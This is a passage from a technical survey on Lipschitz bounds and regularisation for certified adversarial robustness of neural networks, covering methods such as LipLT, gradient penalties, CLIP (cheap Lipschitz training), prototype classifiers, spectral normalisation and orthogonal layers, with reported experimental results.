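Biases determine which neurons are active at the same time. One example is a network that adds up d terms, alternately −max(0, x + b) and +max(0, x + b), each with its own bias b. With biases 1, 2, 3 and so on, neighbouring terms largely cancel, and the true Lipschitz constant is 1. With biases alternating between 1 and −1, the constant grows in proportion to d. The product bound is d in both cases because it does not depend on the biases. LipSDP does not use the biases either, so it also gives both networks the same bound.

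A matrix's condition number is the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest nonzero one, and the matrix is ill-conditioned if this ratio is large. Dividing one ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the network's function unchanged but can greatly increase the product bound.

The theoretical case for the penalty rests mainly on the last of these causes. Kuang and colleagues consider a deep network without activations whose square weight matrices must multiply to the identity, so the true constant is 1. They prove that the product bound P reaches its minimum of 1 exactly when every matrix has condition number 1. The product of all the matrices except the last, W_K, is W_K⁻¹, so P is at least ‖W_K‖ ‖W_K⁻¹‖, which is the condition number of W_K. If P = 1, this number must be 1, and the same argument then applies to the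 remaining matrices. For the pair of layers discussed earlier, one of which doubles what the other halves, minimising the bound would therefore reduce it from 4 to 1 without changing the product of the matrices.

This theorem doesn't cover networks with activations. For these, Kuang and colleagues changed the architecture as well. Each hidden neuron outputs both the cosine and the sine of its input. The squares of the two slopes always add up to one, so the two functions are never flat at the same point. Trigonometric identities let the next weight matrix absorb the biases, so the biases no longer loosen the bound. For a network with one such hidden layer and a first weight matrix W of full rank, they prove that the true constant is at least P / (√2 κ), where κ is the condition number of W.

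They tested the penalty on MNIST and on Iris, a set of 150 flowers with four measurements each. To see how tight the upper bound was, they searched for the pair of inputs whose outputs differed most relative to the distance between the inputs. The steepest slope they found is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, so the upper bound overestimates that constant by at most the factor in the last column.

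| Data and penalty | Product bound | Steepest slope found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, λ = 0 | 179.21 | 105.74 | 1.69 |
| Iris, λ = 0.01 | 5.84 | 5.84 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, λ = 0 | 187.32 | 58.99 | 3.18 |
| MNIST, λ = 0.01 | 5.69 | 5.18 | 1.10 |

The penalty reduced the true constant as well as the bound. On MNIST, the constant was at least 58.99 without the penalty and at most 5.69 with it, a reduction of at least tenfold. Test error on MNIST was 1.41% with the penalty and 1.70% without it. On Iris, the penalised network classified 29 of the 30 test flowers correctly and the unpenalised network 28, a difference too small to mean much, but the penalised network's test loss was 0.093, compared with 0.466 for the other.

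Under projected gradient descent with 40 steps and a budget of 0.5, the penalty also reduced error on MNIST from 13.04% to 4.90%. The smaller Lipschitz bound makes certificates much easier to obtain. To be certified at this budget by the formula M / (√2 L), an input needs a margin M of about 4.0 on the penalised network, compared with about 132 on the unpenalised one.

The evidence for the condition-number explanation is mixed. On MNIST, the penalty moved the singular values of each matrix closer to the largest one, as the theory for linear networks suggests. On Iris, however, Kuang and colleagues used their theorem to compute lower bounds of 25.04 without the penalty and 0.82 with it. These values imply a condition number of about 5 for the first weight matrix in both networks, so better conditioning of that matrix cannot explain why the bound became tight.

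Even without the penalty, the product bound for the MNIST network was at most 3.18 times too large, whereas the gap in ResNet50 is about 40 orders of magnitude. The experiments therefore leave open whether the penalty can close a gap of that size in a deep convolutional network, and how much accuracy would be lost.

In further MNIST experiments with deeper networks, Kuang and colleagues attribute most of the tightness of the bounds to the penalty rather than the special activation. The absolute value often gave the tightest bounds and the best fit, and ReLU the loosest bounds and the worst fit. They also report that a hard limit on a semidefinite bound restricted a ReLU network more than the same limit on the product bound restricted a network with absolute values. Both the activation and the bound differed, so this comparison doesn't show that the product bound is the better one to constrain.

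### LipLT

Instead of training the network until the product bound fits, one can penalise a tighter bound. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, introduced LipLT for this purpose. The method splits each activation into a linear part and a remainder with a smaller Lipschitz constant. For ReLU the split is

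max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2,

and the remainder has a constant of ½ instead of 1. A network with one hidden layer then computes ½W₂W₁x + ½W₂|W₁x|, which gives

L ≤ ½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖.

Since ‖W₂W₁‖ is never larger than ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖, the LipLT bound is never larger than the product bound. For the two layers that undo each other, W₂W₁ is the identity, so LipLT gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 4 = 2.5, which is between the true constant of 1 and the product bound of 4.

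For three weight matrices in a plain ReLU network, the same procedure gives

¼(‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃W₂‖‖W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖‖W₂‖‖W₁‖).

This is an average over all the ways of dividing the chain of matrices into blocks. Each division contributes the product of its blocks' norms, where a block's norm is the norm of its matrices multiplied together. With K matrices there are 2^(K−1) divisions, but a recursion computes the average from a number of norms that grows only with K². Running these calculations in parallel on a graphics processor keeps the time roughly proportional to K. Because one of the terms in the average is the product bound, LipLT can improve on that bound by at most a factor of 2^(K−1), or 64 for a network with seven layers.

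### The certified-radius penalty

Fazlyab and colleagues used LipLT to penalise small certified radii rather than a large Lipschitz constant as such. For an image of class y, let L_yi be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of F_y − F_i, the lead over class i. The certified radius is then the smallest value of

(F_y(x) − F_i(x)) / L_yi

over all rival classes i. Like the finer certificate of Tsuzuku and colleagues, this one benefits when two logits change together. Take a network with one input x and logits 10x and 9x. The logit vector has a Lipschitz constant of √181, or about 13.5, so the basic formula divides the margin by √2 × 13.5, or about 19. The difference between the logits is just x, with a constant of 1, so the pairwise formula gives a radius 19 times larger.

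The smallest value over the rivals changes abruptly when a different rival becomes the closest, which is awkward for gradient descent. The training loss therefore uses the smooth approximation

−(1/t) log Σ exp(−t (F_y(x) − F_i(x)) / L_yi),

where the sum runs over all rivals and the number t > 0 sets the sharpness. The approximation never exceeds the certified radius, and with C classes it falls short by at most log(C − 1)/t. For ten classes and t = 50 that is 0.044. The full objective is the cross-entropy loss plus λ times the average of a decreasing function of this radius over the correctly classified training images. The penalty thus depends on the images through their margins, while the Lipschitz bounds still come from the weights alone.

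For a network trained on MNIST with this penalty, √2 L averaged 2,759.63 with the product bound and 419.83 with LipLT. Bounding each pair of classes directly with LipLT lowered the average to 64.10, so the two steps each reduced it by a factor of about 6.5. At a perturbation budget of 1.58, an image would need a lead of about 4,360 to be certified with the largest of these constants and about 101 with the smallest.

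These numbers overstate the disadvantage of the product bound in training. This network was trained to reduce its LipLT bound rather than its product bound, which certified barely 1% of the MNIST test images at 1.58. GloRo, which trains with the product bound, certified 50.1% of them. This fits the claim by Kuang and colleagues that a bound becomes useful when training penalises that same bound.

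The table compares the certified-radius penalty with GloRo and a 2021 method by Huang and colleagues that uses local Lipschitz bounds. The budget is 1.58 on MNIST and 36/255 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. All the table's values are percentages, and those for the two older methods come from earlier publications.

| Data | Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified robust accuracy |
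|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | GloRo | 92.9 | 68.9 | 50.1 |
| MNIST | Local bounds | 96.3 | 78.2 | 55.8 |
| MNIST | Certified-radius penalty | 96.27 | 88.04 | 63.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Local bounds | 77.4 | 70.4 | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Certified-radius penalty | 74.82 | 72.31 | 64.16 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | GloRo | 35.5 | 32.3 | 22.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Local bounds | 36.9 | 33.3 | 23.4 |
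| Tiny-ImageNet | Certified-radius penalty | 23.97 | 23.04 | 17.98 |

In 2023, Fazlyab and colleagues' results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were competitive with the best certified training methods, including much larger 1-Lipschitz networks. They describe their Tiny-ImageNet result as on par with the state of the art, but its certified robust accuracy is 5.4 percentage points below the best in their own comparison, and its clean accuracy is about 13 points lower. Part of the difficulty may be the number of class pairs, which rises from 45 with 10 classes to 19,900 with 200. Fazlyab and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise bounds can become too slow for training when there are many classes or layers, and that several settings need manual tuning.

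A tighter bound should in principle also help clean accuracy. If the bound is far too large, the optimiser must shrink the weights more than robustness requires, which leaves less freedom to fit the data. Comparing GloRo with the certified-radius penalty is only a rough test of this argument. GloRo has the cruder bound, and its clean accuracy is 3.4 points lower on MNIST, as expected, but 2.2 points higher on CIFAR-10. The two methods also use different loss functions, so the differences can't be attributed to the bound alone.

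### Convex training of shallow networks

All the penalties so far leave training non-convex, so gradient descent may stop at a solution that is far from the best one. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, turn part of the problem into a convex one, which a solver can minimise exactly. Their method applies to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a single output,

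f(x) = Σ α_j max(0, u_jᵀx),

where u_j contains the incoming weights of hidden neuron j and α_j is its outgoing weight. The task is regression, that is, predicting a number. There is no margin here, and the Lipschitz constant instead limits how far an attack can move the prediction: at most Lε for a perturbation of length ε. The objective is half the squared error on the training data plus βρ, where √ρ is the LipSDP bound and β plays the role of λ.

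ReLU makes the squared error non-convex because each neuron can switch on or off for each training example. The method takes a trained network, records which neurons are on for which examples, and keeps this pattern fixed. If a neuron is on for one example and off for another, its new weights must satisfy u_jᵀx ≥ 0 for the first and u_jᵀx ≤ 0 for the second. Under these constraints, each neuron's output is a linear function of its incoming weights. With the outgoing weights also fixed, the prediction is linear in the remaining unknowns, so the squared error is convex.

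The LipSDP condition needs one more restriction, because it multiplies the incoming weights by the auxiliary weights, one per neuron, that make the bound tight. The algorithm therefore alternates between two convex problems:

1. Keep the network fixed and find the auxiliary weights that give the smallest Lipschitz bound.
2. Keep the auxiliary weights fixed and find the incoming weights that minimise the squared error plus the penalty.

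At each step the solver can keep the current solution, so the objective can't increase. Since it also can't fall below zero, its values converge. The final network is therefore at least as good as the original by this objective, and it has the same number of hidden neurons. Some earlier convex methods needed twice as many to ensure that the original network was a possible solution.

The guarantee covers only the training objective. A different on-off pattern might allow a lower value, so the result may not be the best network overall. A lower objective also doesn't guarantee smaller errors on new data or under attack.

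To test this, Yin and Lesage-Landry trained networks with 100 hidden neurons on several public regression datasets and on synthetic data, with ten trials each. The starting networks came from ordinary gradient descent with weight decay, from adversarial training, or from ADMM, an existing non-convex method for minimising the same Lipschitz-penalised objective. They applied the convex method to each starting network and, for comparison, continued training the same network with ADMM. They then measured squared error without an attack and under projected gradient descent attacks with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

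In eight combinations of dataset and starting network, the convex method alone had the lowest median error at all three budgets. These were all three starting networks on "machine", the adversarially trained and ADMM networks on "solar", the gradient-descent and ADMM networks on "wine", and the gradient-descent network on "servo". The method did not achieve this in the other four combinations on these datasets, so the improvement in robustness depends on the data and the starting network.

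The size of the convex problem limits its use, because every hidden neuron needs one constraint per training example. A network with 100 hidden neurons would need six million constraints for the 60,000 training images of MNIST. The method also does not yet cover networks with several hidden layers or several outputs, so it does not apply to the image classifiers that most certified defences are designed for.

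## Penalties computed at sampled inputs

A penalty on the weights limits an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L, and that bound can be far larger than L. Other methods measure how fast the network's output changes at or between particular inputs, and penalise the fastest changes they find. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) compared the two kinds of estimate for image classifiers in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*. The product bound was never below 10¹² and reached 10²³. In an undefended 34-layer network, the highest rate of change they measured at any CIFAR-10 test image was 13.7.

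### Why measured rates give no certificate

The rate of change between two inputs x and x′ is

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖.

By definition, L is at least as large as every such rate. The largest rate in a sample, like the sampled Jacobian norms discussed earlier, is therefore only a lower bound on L, whereas a certificate needs an upper bound.

Suppose a classifier has one input x and one score, and its predicted class depends on whether the score exceeds 0.5. The score is 0 up to x = 0.57, rises linearly to 1 at x = 0.59 and stays there, so its Lipschitz constant L is 50. At the training points 0.4 and 0.6 the gradient is zero, and the average slope between them is 1/0.2 = 5. Using 5 in place of L would imply that the prediction at 0.6 cannot change within a radius of 0.5/5 = 0.1, but it changes at 0.58, which is 0.02 away.

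In *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) warn that the largest gradient over the training data can be "a gross underestimate" of a network's Lipschitz constant. The evidence for penalties computed at sampled inputs is therefore how well the trained networks withstand attacks.

### Penalising the input gradient

Adversarial training with a one-step attack is almost the same as penalising the gradient. Let ℓ(x) be the loss on image x, and let a be a perturbation of length ε. For small ε,

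ℓ(x + a) ≈ ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ(x) · a,

with an error of order ε². The dot product is largest when a points along the gradient, and it then equals ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖. Training on images perturbed in this way minimises ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖, apart from the terms of order ε². If the budget instead limits the change in each pixel value, the best step changes every value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, and the penalty becomes ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. This attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM.

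Finlay and colleagues pointed out this link in their 2018 paper. The one-step attack penalises the average gradient, and they added a penalty of λ times the largest gradient norm in each minibatch, the small group of images used for one weight update. The table gives results for the 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 under projected gradient descent. The median distance is the perturbation length at which the attack fools the network on half the images.

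| Training | Clean error (%) | Error at 0.1 (%) | Error at 1.5 (%) | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.07 | 53.98 | 100 | 0.09 |
| Largest-gradient penalty | 4.28 | 19.13 | 100 | 0.21 |
| One-step adversarial training | 3.58 | 13.54 | 99.92 | 0.30 |
| Both | 4.13 | 12.52 | 99.89 | 0.31 |
| Tanh layer only | 4.05 | 23.97 | 87.75 | 0.34 |
| Tanh layer and largest-gradient penalty | 4.18 | 19.64 | 78.42 | 0.33 |

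The largest-gradient penalty helps considerably on its own at a budget of 0.1, but adds little to one-step adversarial training. The paper's main claim is an 11-percentage-point reduction in error at a budget of 1.5, from the previous best of 89.9%. This reduction depends on an extra layer that limits the size of the normalised logits z by applying t·tanh(z/t). Without this layer, the penalised network misclassified every image at a budget of 1.5.

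A layer that flattens in this way might also make gradients less useful for an attack without making the network more robust. As a partial check, the researchers ran the Boundary attack, which uses only the predicted class, on 1,000 images per network. The Boundary attack was weaker than projected gradient descent on every network.

Stronger penalties improved robustness but reduced clean accuracy. In the paper with Calder, raising the weight on the average gradient from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the median distance from 0.31 to 0.48 and the clean error from 4.13% to 5.37%. This network misclassified 37.2% of images at a Euclidean distance of 100/255, compared with roughly 90% for the adversarially trained network of 2017. When attacks could change every pixel value by up to 8/255, it misclassified 91.6% of images, compared with 54.2% for the 2017 network, which had been trained against this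 kind of attack.

Fitting the training labels does not require a steep function. For a classifier that outputs 0 or 1 for each class, Finlay and colleagues computed the largest rate of change that the CIFAR-10 training labels require. This rate is 0.364, because the closest two images with different labels are about 2.75 apart. By a classical extension theorem, some function fits all the labels without exceeding this rate, if the change in output is measured by the class output that changes most. The largest rate measured in their most heavily defended network was 1.32. But the theorem does not show that a given network can represent such a function, or that the function would classify new images correctly.

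Penalising the gradient of the loss only partly limits how fast the logits change with the input. With two classes and a probability p for the correct one, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is (1 − p) times the gradient of the incorrect class's logit minus the correct class's. If p = 0.999 and the gradient of this difference has norm 100, the gradient of the loss has norm only 0.1. A network could therefore reduce the penalty by becoming more confident, without making its logits less sensitive to the input. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, report that gradient penalties did not mislead attacks in this way in their experiments.

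Training with a gradient penalty requires differentiating the gradient itself, which takes a second pass of backpropagation. A finite-difference estimate of the gradient norm, (ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x))/h, avoids this, where d is the attack direction and h is small, such as 0.001. Finlay and Oberman used this kind of estimate to train ImageNet classifiers in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) applied a gradient-norm penalty to a Swin Transformer, a more recent type of image classifier. The network's accuracy on ImageNet was 51.58% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, when each pixel value could change by up to 4/255. The best adversarially trained network reached 56.12%. The penalised network was trained only on unaltered images, had slightly better clean accuracy, and took 60% of the computation of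 adversarial training with three attack steps.

### LAW and one-step adversarial training

One-step adversarial training is no longer equivalent to a gradient penalty when the loss curves strongly within the perturbation budget. One large step along the initial gradient can then miss the perturbations that raise the loss most, so the network trains on weak adversarial examples. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023) give this as the cause of catastrophic overfitting in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*. In catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under attack rises at first during one-step training and then suddenly collapses. In one of their runs, an existing one-step method ended with 83.82% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under attack.

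Their remedy includes a penalty on the rate of change between two points that the attack has already produced. The attack starts at x + η, where η is random, and ends at x + δ. The penalty is

λ (‖F(x + δ) − F(x + η)‖² + ‖H(x + δ) − H(x + η)‖²) / ‖δ − η‖²,

where H(x) is the vector of features inside the network. It applies only when the optimiser updates the weights, not when the attack chooses δ. Jia and colleagues found that leaving similar penalties out of the attack saved time with little or no loss of robustness.

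For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 per pixel value, the penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.37% to 48.05%. Clean accuracy fell from 86.82% to 82.97%, and training time rose from 51 to 73 minutes. The network without the penalty had not collapsed, so this comparison doesn't show whether the penalty prevents collapse. The full method, LAW, also masks parts of the training images and averages weights over selected training steps. It reached 49.22% in 81 minutes, compared with 48.93% in 265 minutes for multi-step adversarial training.

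### CLIP

Bungert, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP*, search directly for the pairs of inputs between which the output changes fastest. The name stands for "cheap Lipschitz training" and has no connection with the better-known model of the same name that matches images with text. Ideally, the method would minimise the classification loss plus λL. Since L is out of reach, it replaces L with the highest rate in a finite set of input pairs. For each minibatch, the algorithm does the following:

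1. It moves both inputs of every pair a small step in the direction that increases the rate between them.
2. It updates the weights to reduce the classification loss plus λ times the highest rate in the set.
3. It compares accuracy on the training data with a target, then raises λ by a fixed amount if accuracy is above the target and lowers λ otherwise.

In the one-dimensional example, the pair 0.4 and 0.6 has a rate of 5. Moving either point towards the other raises the rate, because the score is flat at both points while the distance between them shrinks. After a step of 0.005 each, the points are at 0.405 and 0.595 and the rate is 5.26. With small enough steps, the points reach the two ends of the slope, where the rate is the true constant of 50. A pair that starts at 0.1 and 0.3 never moves, because both scores are 0 and a small step changes neither.

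The moved pairs carry over to the next minibatch, so the search continues from its last position while the weights change. In a curve-fitting experiment, Bungert and colleagues also drew a new random set of pairs in every epoch (one pass through the training data). With new pairs, the search may find steep regions that the old ones missed, but it has to start again from each new pair. For image classification, the set consisted of 6,000 images held out from the training data, each paired with a noisy copy.

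Because λ is adjusted automatically, the user chooses a training accuracy instead of a penalty weight. Bungert and colleagues proved that, for the ideal objective with the true L, a larger λ can never lower the best solution's training loss or raise its Lipschitz constant. If the solutions converge as λ approaches zero, and a perfect fit is possible, the limit is a perfect fit with the smallest possible Lipschitz constant. If they converge as λ goes to infinity, the limit is a network that gives every input the same output. These theorems do not cover the sampled objective that the algorithm minimises.

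The table shows accuracy in percent on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the attack is projected gradient descent with 100 steps and a Euclidean budget of 2. Weight decay and CLIP both had a target training accuracy of 90%.

| Data | Training | Clean | Noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No penalty | 89.8 | 71.8 | 25.3 |
| MNIST | Weight decay | 89.7 | 71.9 | 24.8 |
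| MNIST | CLIP | 91.6 | 78.0 | 36.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No penalty | 92.0 | 25.7 | 1.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Weight decay | 89.6 | 28.1 | 6.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | CLIP | 88.9 | 23.3 | 13.0 |

CLIP improved accuracy under attack on both datasets, but on Fashion-MNIST it made the network slightly more sensitive to random noise. With a target of 95% on MNIST, it gave no improvement under attack (24.4%), probably because the unpenalised network reached only 95.6% on the training images, which kept λ small. The clean accuracy on MNIST was low, at about 90%, when even simple networks can exceed 98%, perhaps partly because the researchers kept the version of each network that did best under attack during training. Weight decay is also a weak baseline, so these results do not show how CLIP compares with a penalty on the product bound.

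### Lipschitz training for prototype classifiers

A prototype classifier stores one or more typical examples of each class and assigns an input to the class of the nearest one. Euclidean distance between raw images poorly reflects how similar their content is, so a neural network first maps each image to a shorter vector, its embedding. Suppose an embedding is 3 away from the nearest prototype of a wrong class and 1 away from the nearest prototype of the correct class. Moving the embedding by r changes each distance by at most r, so the gap of 2 cannot close until r reaches 1. Half the gap is therefore a robust radius in embedding space.

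Khalid and Paaßen's April 2026 conference paper, *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, gives a theorem that converts this radius into one around the image. If the classifier is robust within distance r of the embedding, and the embedding network has a Lipschitz constant of at most L around the image, the whole model is robust within r/L of the image. This holds because a perturbation no longer than r/L moves the embedding by at most L × r/L = r. With r = 1 and L = 2, the radius around the image is 0.5.

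To encourage a small L, the method adds Gaussian noise to each training image x to obtain a neighbour y. In the version of Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, the training loss is cross-entropy plus λ times the sum over all training images of

max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖²),

where φ is the embedding network. The term is zero for every pair whose rate is at most L. It needs one extra forward pass per minibatch and no search, and the method draws new neighbours each time.

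The loss has three hyperparameters. L is the desired limit on the rate of change, λ sets the weight of violations, and the standard deviation σ of the noise determines how far away the neighbours lie. A smaller L also draws the embeddings together, which reduces r, so the radius r/L does not necessarily grow. If σ is too small, the network may respect the limit only very close to the training images. If σ is too large, the limit is easy to meet because the allowed distance L‖x − y‖ keeps growing while the distance between the embeddings levels off.

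Khan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes with 9,469 training images. They trained embedding networks with and without the Lipschitz term, froze them, and attached a linear classifier, a linear support vector machine or a prototype classifier. They chose L = 0.032 because the term had almost no effect at values of about 0.7 and above, while L = 0 gave nearly the same training curves as 0.032.

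The method worked best on MNIST. With a budget of 0.2 per pixel value, the prototype classifier with Lipschitz training kept 52.9% accuracy under projected gradient descent, while all models without it fell to nearly zero. Another attack, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation, needed perturbations with an average length of 2.93 with Lipschitz training, up from 1.57 without it. On CIFAR-10 this length was 0.194 with or without Lipschitz training, and on Imagenette the increase from 0.387 to 0.414 was within one standard deviation. Lipschitz training raised the prototype classifier's clean accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on MNIST but lowered it by 2.7 on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on Imagenette.

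The choice of classifier often mattered more than the Lipschitz term. Even without the term, the prototype classifier was the most robust of the three under FGSM on all datasets. The theorem does not distinguish between the prototype classifier and the support vector machine, since both are designed to produce large margins, but the support vector machine gained much less from Lipschitz training on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette, the support vector machine was the more robust of the two under projected gradient descent. Khan and colleagues do not explain these differences.

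The conference paper had reported more consistent gains, using L = 1 and only FGSM attacks. Khan and colleagues later disclosed that in preliminary experiments with L = 1 they had mistakenly run the attack on the sum of the classification loss and the Lipschitz term. The term opposes the attack, so the models looked much more robust than they were. This casts doubt on the conference results, especially since the later experiments suggest that the term has almost no effect at L = 1.

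The next table shows how well the networks respected the limit of 0.032 on the sampled training pairs.

| Data | λ | Pairs above the limit (%) | Mean rate | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 86.7 | 0.049 | 98.47 |
| MNIST | 10 | 25.2 | 0.028 | 98.32 |
| MNIST | 100 | 4.1 | 0.021 | 98.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100.0 | 0.200 | 78.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.2 | 0.081 | 75.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 40.1 | 0.034 | 67.00 |
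| Imagenette | 1 | 98.3 | 0.103 | 76.36 |
| Imagenette | 10 | 55.1 | 0.041 | 66.49 |
| Imagenette | 100 | 13.1 | 0.023 | 30.69 |

The main experiments used λ = 10, at which 95% of the CIFAR-10 pairs exceeded the limit. At λ = 100, 40% still exceeded it, and clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower. The same increase in λ lowered clean accuracy on Imagenette by almost 36 points.

Random noise is also a much milder test than an attack. The MNIST embedding has 16 dimensions, so if the network is roughly linear near an image, at most 16 independent directions out of 784 can affect the embedding. On average, random noise has 16/784, or 1/49, of its squared length in those directions, so the steepest rate must be at least seven times the mean rate, or about 0.2 at λ = 10. The same calculation for CIFAR-10, with 64 dimensions out of 3,072, gives at least 0.56. Both are far above 0.032, even though the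 mean rate on MNIST is below it.

The Lipschitz term in Khan and colleagues' method penalises violations only at sampled neighbours, and they assume rather than prove that the classifiers are robust in embedding space. They state that r/L is therefore not a certified radius and that all the robustness they report is empirical. They tested only three attacks, each with a single random start, and left a test with AutoAttack to future work.

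## Layers with a built-in Lipschitz bound

With a penalty, the Lipschitz constant depends on how training turns out, and a rate of change measured only at sampled inputs is not enough to certify robustness. Layers with a built-in bound avoid both problems. Most multiply their input by a matrix Φ(θ) whose singular values are at most one for any values of the free parameters θ. With 1-Lipschitz activations, the whole network then has L ≤ 1, so a margin of M gives a certified radius of M/√2. The designs differ in how much of the allowed slope a network can use and in how much computation Φ needs.

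### Spectral normalisation

The simplest map divides a matrix by its spectral norm:

Φ(θ) = θ / ‖θ‖.

Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weight matrix by its spectral norm. Miyato and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a second network trained to detect generated images. Power iteration estimates the norm at each training step. The divided matrix can be stored after training, so predictions take no more computation than in an ordinary network.

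Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so a weight matrix divided by the estimate can have a Lipschitz constant slightly above one. A sound certificate therefore needs an upper bound on the norm, computed after training with Gram iteration or a similar method.

Dividing a weight matrix by its largest singular value also shrinks all the others. A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0.5 ends up with 1, 0.33 and 0.17. If the singular directions of ten such layers align, a difference between two inputs along the middle direction shrinks by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Backpropagation multiplies by the transposed matrices, which have the same singular values, so the gradients that reach the early layers also shrink. The certificate is still computed with a Lipschitz constant of one, even if the logits barely change with the input, so the margins and certified radii are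 small.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, found that training rarely raises all the smaller singular values to one, although in principle it could. They measured the effect with the Wasserstein distance between two sets of data, which is the largest difference in average output that a single-output 1-Lipschitz function can produce between the sets. A network trained to maximise this difference gives a lower bound on the distance, so a higher estimate means the network uses more of its allowed slope. For real and generated MNIST digits, three-layer ReLU networks reached 0.95 with spectral normalisation and 1.40 with weight matrices whose singular values were all close to one.

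### Orthogonal layers

A square matrix whose singular values all equal one is orthogonal, so it preserves the length of every vector. A matrix with more columns than rows can at best have orthonormal rows, in which case it preserves the length of vectors in its row space and maps vectors orthogonal to that space to zero.

Anil and colleagues proved that if a single-output network with spectral norms of at most one has a gradient of length one almost everywhere, each weight matrix can be replaced by one whose singular values all equal one without changing the function. Requiring singular values of one therefore does not exclude the steepest functions these networks can represent.

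The Cayley transform produces orthogonal matrices from arbitrary parameters. Set A = θ − θᵀ, which makes A skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A), and let

Q = (I + A)(I − A)⁻¹.

Q preserves length because A is skew-symmetric. For any vector v, vᵀAv = 0, so Av is perpendicular to v. By Pythagoras, v − Av and v + Av both have squared length ‖v‖² + ‖Av‖². This is zero only when v is zero, so I − A is invertible and any vector u can be written as v − Av. Then Qu = v + Av, which has the same length as u.

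For example, let θ have rows (2, 0.1) and (0.6, −1). Then A has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), and Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Q is a rotation by about 53 degrees. The diagonal entries of θ have no effect, and changing the other two changes only the angle.

If A has rows (0, −a) and (a, 0), the rotation angle is 2 arctan(a), which approaches 180 degrees as a grows but never reaches it. More generally, Luo and colleagues state that the Cayley transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix that has −1 as an eigenvalue. In two dimensions, this excludes the half-turn and all reflections.

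The matrix exponential e^A = I + A + A²/2 + … is also orthogonal when A is skew-symmetric. In the example it rotates by a radians, so a = π gives the half-turn, but it cannot produce reflections. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, derive both maps from the motion of a point whose velocity at position x is Ax. The velocity is always perpendicular to the position, so the point stays at the same distance from the origin. The exponential follows this motion exactly, and the Cayley transform corresponds to a midpoint approximation that also preserves the distance. A plain step from x to x + Ax does not preserve it, and lengthens every vector by 12% when a = 0.5.

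Block reflector layers (BRO), which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2025, build reflections directly:

Q = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ.

This reverses the part of a vector in the space spanned by the columns of θ and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. If θ is the single column (1, 2), Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6), a reflection that the Cayley transform cannot produce. θ needs fewer columns than rows, because an invertible square θ always gives Q = −I, so the parameters have no effect. The matrix to invert, θᵀθ, is small when θ has few columns.

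One can also start from any matrix and move it towards the nearest orthogonal one. Björck orthonormalisation, in its simplest form, replaces each singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2, the same map as a Parseval gradient step with ηβ = 1/4. Unlike the Parseval step, it is applied inside the forward pass and differentiated through, so the classification loss cannot undo it. Anil and colleagues used two or three rounds per pass during training and at least 15 at the end. If one first scales the matrix so that no singular value exceeds one, stopping early is safe because the map keeps values between 0 and 1 within that range. The layer may then shrink some signals but cannot break the bound. The matrix products are slow, however, and ten rounds on a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix took 0.21 seconds.

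### Convolutions

A convolutional layer slides a small kernel across the image and combines the channels (the numbers stored at each position) of neighbouring positions. This map is linear, but an orthogonal kernel matrix does not by itself make the whole map orthogonal, because the kernel is applied to overlapping patches. Brau and colleagues distinguish two ways to extend the maps to convolutions.

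In the kernel form, Φ turns the free parameters into an ordinary small kernel. Spectral normalisation does this by dividing the kernel by the norm of the whole convolution. Storing the finished kernel after training lets the layer run as fast as an unconstrained one.

Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) is a partial exception. It applies the exponential series to a skew-symmetric kernel, and each power in the series requires another convolution. The layer truncates the series after several terms and recomputes them for every input, so each additional term also slows inference.

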